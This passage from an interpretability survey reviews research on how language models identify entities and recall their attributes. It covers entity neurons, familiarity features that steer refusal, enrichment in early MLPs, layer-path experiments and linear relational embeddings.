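where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores high if its activation is far from its usual level and about the same in every prompt about the entity. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

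In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the candidate neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although nothing in the method favors early layers. For Barack Obama it was neuron 10,941 in layer 2, and most misspellings and rephrasings of his name led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons encode who or what a name refers to, not how it is written.

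The score has two weaknesses. The team used only two prompts per entity, so a small standard deviation may be due to chance. The score also measures only how steadily a neuron responds to one entity, not whether it stays inactive for others. In the published list of 200 neurons, three pairs of entities share a neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the team took its measurements, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than the entity. This can't explain every neuron on the list, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. But the neurons listed for the films *Up* and *Cars* may also respond to the words, since a prompt like "The origin of Up" gives little indication that it refers to a film.

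### Suppressing and activating a cell

Yona and colleagues then tested whether the candidate neurons affect recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. For Obama's neuron, a score for recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, in which recall fell substantially for the matching entity without a general breakdown.

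This is good evidence that the neurons are selective, but weaker evidence that recall depends on them. A factor of −3 writes three times the opposite of the neuron's contribution into the residual stream, rather than just removing it, which could disrupt recall even if other neurons would normally be enough.

The opposite test was to activate a neuron where the entity's name was missing. The team replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then changed the neuron for one entity:

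$$a_j \leftarrow m_j + \alpha\,(v_j - m_j)$$

Here $m_j$ is the neuron's value for the average entity, $v_j$ is its value for the chosen one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An answer passed if its first token was among the model's five most likely tokens. There were 262 questions for the neurons that had passed the suppression test, and the model could answer 109 of them when given the real name. With the name hidden and the right neuron activated, it answered 63.3% of those 109. With only the average vector or with another entity's neuron, it answered 1.8% in each case. Activating the top five neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

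The result differs sharply from the controls, but the 63.3% comes from favorable conditions. All 200 entities are popular, and the test covers only neurons that had already passed the suppression test and facts that the model already knew. The average vector may already encode that X is some well-known entity, so that the neuron only has to specify which one. The team also tried strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best for each entity. The highest strengths push the neuron far outside its normal range.

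### Entity cells in other models

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the suppression test. Chat training evidently leaves the neurons mostly in place. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same developer, also had its candidate neurons in early layers, but suppressing and activating them gave less consistent results.

The evidence is much weaker in other families. In the table, an entity passes injection if activating its neurons (up to five) brought the answer to at least 30% of its normal probability and did clearly better than the controls.

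| Model | Pass suppression, of 200 | Of these, pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers. Different forms of a name led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. In OLMo, the best of the four, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall of the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may partly explain these results, but they have not tested this.

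### Whether one neuron stores an entity

In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing neuron 10,941 removes most of the model's recall of Barack Obama, and activating it brings back facts about him even when his name is absent. For nearly every entity, the next four neurons add nothing. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the model stores Obama in that one neuron.

On the alternative reading, the neuron gives access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the network. A neuron can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, in varying amounts, and more than 20 layers then process the result. If those layers can supply Obama's wife and birthplace, the neuron's vector doesn't have to contain them. Yona and colleagues prefer this view, describing the cells as a "vocabulary" of entities that gives access to facts distributed over the network.

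For facts, the second reading is more plausible, because the experiments show only that the model can get to facts from the neuron, not that any fact is in the neuron itself. It is harder to tell whether the *identity* of an entity is in one neuron. Obama's neuron may be only the most consistent of many that respond to him, and it could substitute for the others when amplified to many times its normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case in neurons that reliably identified the phrase "social security" only in combination. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* found that in Phi-2, zeroing any single attention or MLP block after the first layer had little effect on the final vector for a name, which also suggests that many components contribute.

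Neuroscientists have had the same argument. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the grandmother cell began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron that seems dedicated to one person may not have been tested on the other things it responds to. For Qwen2.5-7B, the useful tests would be to set the neuron to zero instead of reversing it, to activate it at its normal strength, and to search ordinary text for whatever else activates it.

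### Features for known and unknown entities

A model might also encode whether it recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders. The interpretable parts of a sparse autoencoder, called features, each have their own direction in the residual stream.

They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of the two kinds of name:

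$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities. To find general features, the team chose those with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. One feature responded to known names of every type. Another responded to the invented names of a player (Wilson Brown), a film ("20 Angry Men") and a Beatles song ("Turquoise Submarine").

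It also responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, most misspellings of Obama's name still activated the neuron for Obama. The two models may handle misspellings differently, or a misspelled name may activate an entity's neuron and still register as unfamiliar. Since Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's answers, their features could reflect whether the model can recall an entity's attributes as much as whether it recognizes the name.

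The features influence whether the model refuses to answer. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the same model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. They used 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the model already declined to answer. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%. Adding the known-entity feature lowered them slightly, and in one case the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown. Changing the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals.

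The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it had any training in when to refuse, so chat training seems to have adapted an existing signal to control refusal. The signal also affects recall. In the upper layers, some attention heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even when the entity was well known.

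The steering vectors were about twice as long as the vectors they modified, so the results don't show how much the features matter at their normal strength. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Refusal by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, mapped which features activate or suppress others, and tested the resulting hypotheses on the model itself.

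When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it had no record of him. The map showed that any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and that features for unfamiliar names increase that group's activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general ones for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". In this account, the model doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown, because it refuses by default unless other features suppress the refusal.

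Interventions supported most of this. Boosting the known-entity and known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening the known-answer features for Jordan sometimes made the model produce words like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. Interesting effects also generally required intervention strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

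Other models may not refuse by default. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found nearly the opposite order. Components that promote answering act in earlier layers, and components that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to outweigh them. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of questions that had no available answer. Those questions involved problems such as missing context or the lack of a definite solution, rather than unfamiliar names, so both results could be right. However, default refusal is not yet established as a general mechanism.

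A model can carry a signal that separates real entities from invented ones without using it to decide whether to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve newer models from four families on real and invented Polish people and places. Probes could tell real from invented entities in every family. But among the largest models from each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer, and it refused far more often for people (52% to 64% of answers) than for cities (3%). The other three never refused in 1,600 answers each.

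In Gemma-4-12B, steering away from familiarity raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead.

Steering of this kind changes whether a model answers, but doesn't necessarily change which facts it can recall. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a direction in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that controls how a reply begins. Steering against refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, but correct answers stayed correct.

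### Recognition without the facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. It answered when asked about Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, but named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. It had apparently recognized Karpathy's name, and this was enough to prevent a refusal even though it lacked the requested fact.

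This explains why errors are likely for moderately well-known entities, whose names a model may recognize more readily than it recalls their attributes. Invented names may not be a separate problem, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same with nonexistent concepts as with rare real ones.

Qwen3-14B appears to recognize many entities that it can't answer questions about accurately. A probe on its vectors separated Brzezinka's real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities. Brzezinka cautions that real names may also look more natural than invented ones, and a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. The probe's advantage over that classifier is modest, so some of the apparent recognition may be a response to how plausible a name looks.

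## Adding attributes to the entity's representation

In the standard account, once a model has identified "Pietro Mennea" as a particular person, its early and middle MLPs add his attributes, such as his sport and nationality, to the vector at the last subject token. Researchers call this step enrichment, and it happens whether or not the text that follows involves those attributes.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized picture of this step that resembles the key-value reading of MLPs. One matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the next adds "plays basketball" to the residual stream, though real models are much messier.

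The case for enrichment rests on four claims: the attributes are missing from the embeddings, they appear at the last subject token, early MLPs add them there, and the model's answer depends on them.

### From embeddings to attribute-rich vectors

To test the first two claims, Geva and colleagues needed a way to count attributes. For each entity $s$, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept those that contained the exact name in the text or a title. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, very common words and fragments of one or two characters. The result was a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of candidate attributes, with about 1,150 tokens per entity for GPT-2. They then applied the logit lens to the entity's vector and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, $\mathcal{T}$. The attributes rate is the share of these that belong to the set:

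$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at this token than at the first token of the name, the token after the name or the end of the prompt. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

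A token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would be in a typical set only about 2% of the time, so 50% is far above chance. But the rate only measures whether tokens are associated with the subject, which doesn't show that the model knows facts about it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Words like "career" and "National" would count for almost any athlete.

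The embeddings scored much lower. When the team averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a name, the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. These figures best support the claim, because averaging mixes informative tokens with uninformative ones. The best single token in each name scored 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, more than half the rate GPT-J eventually reaches. That makes sense for a name like "iPod Classic", whose first word already suggests Apple. So the embeddings contain some attributes, but not most of them.

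### Can the lens read early layers?

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, where vectors may use different coordinates from the output. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 include "Jr", "Sr" and "senior". "Hockey" and "NHL" are among the top tokens at layer 35, with only 13 layers left. Either the model adds his sport surprisingly late, or it adds the sport earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

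*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the lens's readouts from early layers. At the position where a model predicts the next word, these readouts matched the final prediction much more often for determiners, prepositions and punctuation than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Attributes are mostly nouns and adjectives, so an early readout could easily miss them.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate. This is a fair defense of the claim that the vectors become richer, but it doesn't establish when. The curve could look much the same if the attributes were all present by layer 10 and later layers only converted them into the output's coordinates.

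### What the early MLPs contribute

To find where the attributes come from, Geva and colleagues then used a method they call sublayer knockout. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate much later, at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs. Because they always read the vector at layer 40, this comparison largely avoids the problem with early readouts.

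The knockout shows that the attributes depend on the early MLPs, but not that the early MLPs store them. GPT-2 XL, the model in these experiments, is slow to join word pieces. Without its early MLPs, it may never form the entity's name, which it needs to look up the attributes.

For more direct evidence, the team split the MLP outputs into the contributions of individual neurons and read the largest ones with the lens. In layer 4, one neuron's contribution to the vector for Leonard Bernstein promoted "violin", "opera" and "composer". In layer 20, a neuron's contribution to the vector for Beats Music promoted "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". The team picked these examples by hand and did not measure how common such contributions are. Most of the examples also look more like topics than facts, since a neuron that promotes "violin" and "opera" would be useful for hundreds of musicians.

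The importance of early MLPs may also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the strongest effects in Qwen models are in early attention layers instead.

### Whether the answer depends on enrichment

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model that builds an attribute-rich vector uses it to get its answer. They gave the later attention layers an early version of the entity's vector in place of the current one. The upper attention layers then promoted the correct attribute up to 50% less often, so at least part of recall depends on how the vector changes between those two versions.

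Newer models also rely on the vector at the entity's token through the early and middle layers. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the entity, such as France and Japan, and copied the vector at that token from one run into the other. This switched the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% in late layers, because the information had already moved to the end of the prompt. The results were similar in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2.

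However, the swap works just as well in the earliest layers, where it amounts to replacing the word "France" with "Japan". The experiment shows where the model gets its information about the entity, and up to which layer, but not whether the vector contains "Paris" or only "France".

Models that answer questions about pictures can be used to test this account. A typical one converts a picture into vectors and passes them to a language model, which must identify the entity shown before it can recall facts about it. If recall needs the early MLPs, a model that identifies the entity too late should do worse. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 such models in *Too Late to Recall*, counting only pictures whose subject the model had identified correctly. Eleven answered fewer factual questions correctly from a picture than a language model did from the entity's name. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored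 19%, against 30% for the language model it was built on.

In three LLaVA models that had lost a lot of accuracy, probes could not reliably identify the entity in a picture until the middle or late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy, the probes did well across all layers. For questions that the LLaVA models got wrong but their original language models got right, Venhoff and colleagues copied the early MLP outputs for the entity's name from the language model into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Putting the same outputs at random positions corrected 16%.

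This is good evidence that early MLPs produce something recall depends on, although most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. As in the other experiments, the MLP outputs may have helped by identifying the entity as well as by supplying its attributes.

### Athletes and their sports

One way to get past this ambiguity is to study a single attribute closely, as Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by an example about golf. The prompts covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, and for each athlete the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

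A probe for an athlete's sport can be built from the model's own weights instead of being trained. An attention head in layer 16 helps carry the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. Combining this head's matrix with the output matrix gives the directions that the head converts into "baseball", "basketball" and "football". When this probe replaced all of the model's processing of the name from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

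The probe also worked much earlier, identifying the sport with about 90% accuracy at layer 6 and improving little after layer 8. At least for this attribute and model, then, the sport is present early in a form that a suitable method can read, which the logit lens had left uncertain. The team also successfully trained an ordinary probe on these vectors, and patching only the part of the vector that it reads affected the model's output. Swapping the whole vector is weaker evidence that the output depends on the sport, because the vector also carries the name.

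The team next removed the parts of the model that the lookup did not need. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm, so by layer 2 the last token already has the information it needs from the rest of the name. This suggests that layers 0 and 1 bring the pieces of the name together, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 map the name to a sport. A model reduced to these parts was still right about 85% of the time.

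For names of two tokens, the input to this lookup is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. Adding further linear steps could not produce the right sports. For any linear function $f$,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If $f$ is the score for basketball and both real players score high, at least one of the recombined names must also score high. Responding to the combination of names requires nonlinear steps, which the model's MLPs provide.

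### Why the neuron-by-neuron explanation failed

Google DeepMind's researchers ultimately wanted to explain how the neurons in these five layers perform the lookup. They say they mostly failed, but the experiments ruled out some simple explanations.

Two experiments gave evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that certain neurons each recognize a full name and immediately write out everything the model knows about that person. Such neurons would work independently of each other, but cutting the connections between the MLPs clearly hurt performance. They would also matter equally for every fact about a person, but disabling neurons one at a time showed that, across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate overlap was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic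 appearances, possibly because both answers are years.

A third test measured how far a neuron responds to the combination "Michael Jordan" beyond its responses to the two names separately:

$$\text{excess} = E(\text{both}) - E(\text{only Michael}) - E(\text{only Jordan}) + E(\text{neither})$$

Here $E$ is the average activation. The excess is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it detects the combination. The team measured how much of the total excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the median share was about 23%. The names had therefore mostly been combined in earlier layers.

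The other explanation, called hash and lookup, has two stages. Early MLPs scramble the names so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer resemble each other, and later MLPs map each scrambled name to a sport. A probe for sport improved fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the first stage were pure scrambling, the probe would have found nothing there and then improved suddenly. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which would not happen if they had learned nothing about particular people. However, their outputs broke up most of the additive structure of the names. A looser version of the idea could be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

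One neuron, number 6,045 in layer 5, did have a recognizable role. It distinguished baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and replacing its activation with the average made the model worse at predicting "baseball". Part of its role was to amplify a signal from earlier layers. On Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External links".

Failure was perhaps likely for this kind of fact. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett played baseball, so the model has to memorize each case, and there may be no simple pattern for researchers to find. There were also only 1,500 facts from which to explain the behavior of about 50,000 neurons.

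Learned features, a better unit of analysis than neurons, have helped only partly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) used them to repeat the Michael Jordan example in a different model. It found basketball features that promote the answer, and a feature in layer 1 that already identifies "Michael Jordan". But the features at "Jordan" also included some for other celebrities and some that respond to unrelated ideas, and the paper describes the result as "a complex set of mechanisms".

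Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are more optimistic about neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons account almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When a question requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carry out particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state. Changing those neurons changes the answer. This makes it less likely that neurons are the wrong units to study. But finding the neurons that carry out a step is easier than explaining how their weights encode thousands of separate facts, as the Google DeepMind team tried to do.

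### Following one fact through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked the coarser question of which layers a model needs to work out one attribute of one entity. They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They began by finding the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. In an operation they call *lock*, they took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer $\ell$ and used them in all later layers as well:

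$$O^{(e,\,\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(e,\,\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

Here $O^{(e,\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ at the entity's tokens. The rest of the prompt runs normally. The completion layer is the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". With layers numbered from 0, it averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as 15 or 20.

Next they tested whether all the layers up to that point are necessary. Their test, called *isolate*, uses a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They choose a few layers to form a path. Merkel's embedding goes straight into the first of these, and each later layer on the path receives the output of the one before. The skipped layers receive the vectors for Gates. If the model still answers "German", processing Merkel's name does not require the skipped layers.

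A greedy search finds the path by making the longest possible jump at each step. In the Merkel example, the completion layer is 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From the output of layer 4, the search can jump to layer 8. It continues until the vector needs no further processing.

The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. No single layer retrieves the fact, which agrees with the gradual lookup in Pythia. Hochman and colleagues also emphasize that paths skip layers, but this is much more typical of Qwen, where 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer. Only 33.1% did in Llama, so for most facts Llama needed every layer from the first to the end of the path.

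*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found a need for several layers in a model that fills in masked words rather than writing from left to right. In causal tracing, restoring any single early MLP had almost no effect, about 0.03 at most. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781, and adding the attention output of layer 0 raised this to 0.943.

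### Second paths to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the completion layer. They found a different path that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The second paths were longer, ended much deeper in the network and skipped many more layers. The table gives averages for the first three rows.

| | Llama, first path | Llama, second path | Qwen, first path | Qwen, second path |
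|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps, with the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Wrong answer with only the final vector | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Entity's name readable on the path | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

Parts of the two paths are sometimes interchangeable. For about a third of the prompts in each model, combining the beginning of the first path with the end of the second still produced the right answer. This redundancy complicates editing a fact by changing one layer.

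The fourth row of the table is a problem for the simplest version of enrichment, in which the model stores what it needs in one vector and reads the answer from it. The researchers took Merkel's vector from the end of the path, used it in all later layers, and gave every earlier layer the vectors for Gates. The final vector was not enough to produce the expected answer ("German" in this example) for 44.5% of facts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In these cases, later words in the prompt apparently also need information from the entity's name in earlier layers.

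The failures may also occur because the earlier layers pass on information about Gates, which may conflict with the final vector for Merkel. To remove this conflict, the team put Merkel's final vector into every layer. Llama still failed on 37% of facts and Qwen on 63%, but this test also has a weakness, because early layers never normally receive such a vector. How often the final vector is sufficient therefore remains uncertain. It is necessary, since replacing it and everything after it with the vectors for Gates led to a wrong answer more than 99% of the time on first paths.

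The last row shows how often at least one vector along the first path made the model write out the entity's full name when tested with Patchscopes. This happened for only 12.9% of first paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Models evidently don't have to reach a state from which they can write out the name before they retrieve an attribute. They may still identify the entity first, because a vector can pick out a person without containing the spelling of the name. But some attributes may need little identification. "Angela Merkel" looks like a German name, so a model could often guess the mother tongue of someone with such a name without identifying the person. That may be one reason why some paths are so short.

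The method's greedy search misses many combinations of layers, so the true number of paths is probably higher. More importantly, the researchers found the second paths by disrupting the model's normal processing. They say it is unclear whether a model ever uses these paths in an ordinary run, or whether they are left over from training.

The depth of the second paths also depends on how the researchers look for them. In a check, they gave each skipped layer the most recent vector for Merkel instead of a vector for Gates. The first paths hardly changed and the second paths had similar lengths, so the finding that models need several layers is fairly robust. But in Llama, the second paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

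### When the question comes first

The causal mask keeps information about the requested attribute out of the entity's vector only when the entity comes first, as in "Beats Music is owned by". In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the position of "Merkel" can attend to "mother tongue", so the model may retrieve only her language.

This limits what the path experiments can establish, because most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the relation first. Their results describe how a model computes a requested attribute at the entity's tokens, but they can't show that it would add the same attribute without the request, which is the central idea of enrichment. The team compared the two orders and found no strong trend, apart from a difference in where Llama's paths ended, but few prompts had the entity first. Agarwal's France and Japan prompts also name the relation before the entity.

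*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that word order can change the apparent mechanism. When the entity came first in the prompt, the relation affected the last position clearly earlier than the entity did. When the relation came first, in templates such as "Tell me that the <relation> of <subject> is", it still affected the last position earlier, but the gap was much less obvious.

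Geva and colleagues used prompts in both orders. They checked the effect of order when they blocked attention, but not when they measured the attributes rate. The rate is still less vulnerable to this problem than the path experiments, because its lists contain many words unrelated to the question, which would be odd if the model looked up only the requested information.

In the cleanest test, from *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's team gave Pythia 2.8B only an athlete's name after a start marker, with no question and no example about golf. The same probe could still read the sport from an early layer, with slightly lower accuracy. Pythia therefore adds the sport even when the context doesn't call for it. But sport is probably a famous athlete's most prominent attribute, so the result may not extend to a birthplace or a mother's name.

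There is some evidence that models retrieve less prominent attributes only after the relation appears in the prompt. *Back Attention* (2025) analyzed 889 prompts in which the entity comes first, such as "Mozart's mother is". At the entity's position, lower layers added general information about Mozart. At the positions of the relation and the last token, deeper layers combined that information with "mother" to produce "Maria", or with "father" to produce "Leopold". In such cases, the vector at "Mozart" may never contain "Maria". A fuller test would use both common and obscure attributes, and compare prompts with the entity first, prompts with the relation first, and prompts containing only the name.

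## The form in which attributes are held

Researchers usually count an attribute as present in a vector only if a simple operation can read it out. Without this requirement, even the embedding of "Mozart" would contain his mother's name, because the rest of the model can derive "Maria" from it. Every fact would then be present from the start, and enrichment would add nothing. The most common operation is a linear map plus a constant, which can rotate, stretch and shift a vector but can't look up arbitrary combinations of names. If such a map gives the right sport for athletes it was not fitted on, the model has probably already looked up the sport.

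### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how far this works, using a map called a linear relational embedding (LRE). Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the vector at the last subject token in some middle layer, and $o$ the final vector at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model does in between is a complicated function $F$, which the LRE replaces with

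$$o = F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

The matrix $W$, the vector $b$ and the number $\beta$ are the same for every musician, so only $s$ can make the answer "trumpet" rather than "guitar".

The team did not train $W$. They took eight examples of the relation and computed the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at each one. This matrix records how much every coordinate of $o$ changes when a coordinate of $s$ changes slightly. Averaging over the examples gives

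$$W = \text{mean}_i\,[J_i], \qquad b = \text{mean}_i\,[F(s_i) - J_i s_i]$$

Transformers rescale their vectors as they go, and as a result the Jacobians underestimate how much $o$ changes. The factor $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also apply $\beta$ inside the constant, which lets them rearrange the formula:

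$$\beta W s + b = \bar{o} + \beta \left( W s - \text{mean}_i\,[J_i s_i] \right)$$

The first term, $\bar{o}$, called the anchor, is the model's average output vector for the eight examples. The second term depends on how the new subject differs from those in the examples. Without the extra scaling, the anchor dominates and the map gives much the same output for every subject.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the full model's, whether or not that token is correct. It considers only the first token of the answer. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested. But no linear method they tried exceeded 6% for a company's chief executive, although GPT-J named the right one for 69 companies. Maps applied to the embedding of the subject's name instead of a middle-layer vector also did badly,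 so the early layers evidently do much of the processing the map depends on.

A faithful map might still describe information that the model ignores. To check, the team ran the map backwards:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here $o'$ is the output vector for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. If the map is right, adding $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". For the relations they examined layer by layer, this worked about as well as substituting Cat Stevens's whole vector. The success rate, which they call causality, correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 across relations.

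For an athlete's sport, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, and then its faithfulness collapsed. Faithfulness kept improving past layer 17 when the prompt gave only names and sports, as in "LeBron James basketball". In the upper layers, the vector at the name probably shifts to predicting the next word, and keeps the sport only if the sport is the next word.

A vector can also contain an answer that the model does not give. When a prompt repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. An LRE applied to the vector at the entity's last mention ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

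### What the matrix and the constant contribute

The evidence suggests that $W$ often does something less specific than picking out the relation, which would require one matrix for capitals and another for largest cities.

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, dropped the constant and kept only $Ws$. This reduced faithfulness in GPT-J less for relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, than for other relations, including encyclopedic facts. Faithfulness fell from 95% to 90% for the 14 word-form relations and from 61% to 40% for the others.

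Rohweder and colleagues tested what the anchor, the LRE's constant term, contributes in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with public training data. They used 22 countries, including Canada and Australia, whose capital is not their largest city. The LRE for capitals produced the right answer for 12 of them. When the researchers combined its anchor with the subject-dependent term from the LRE for largest cities, the result still produced 12 capitals. The anchor alone produced none. Here, the country's vector and the matrix seem to supply cities associated with the country, while the anchor determines which kind of city ranks highest. The opposite swap worked less well, preserving 8 of 12 largest cities.

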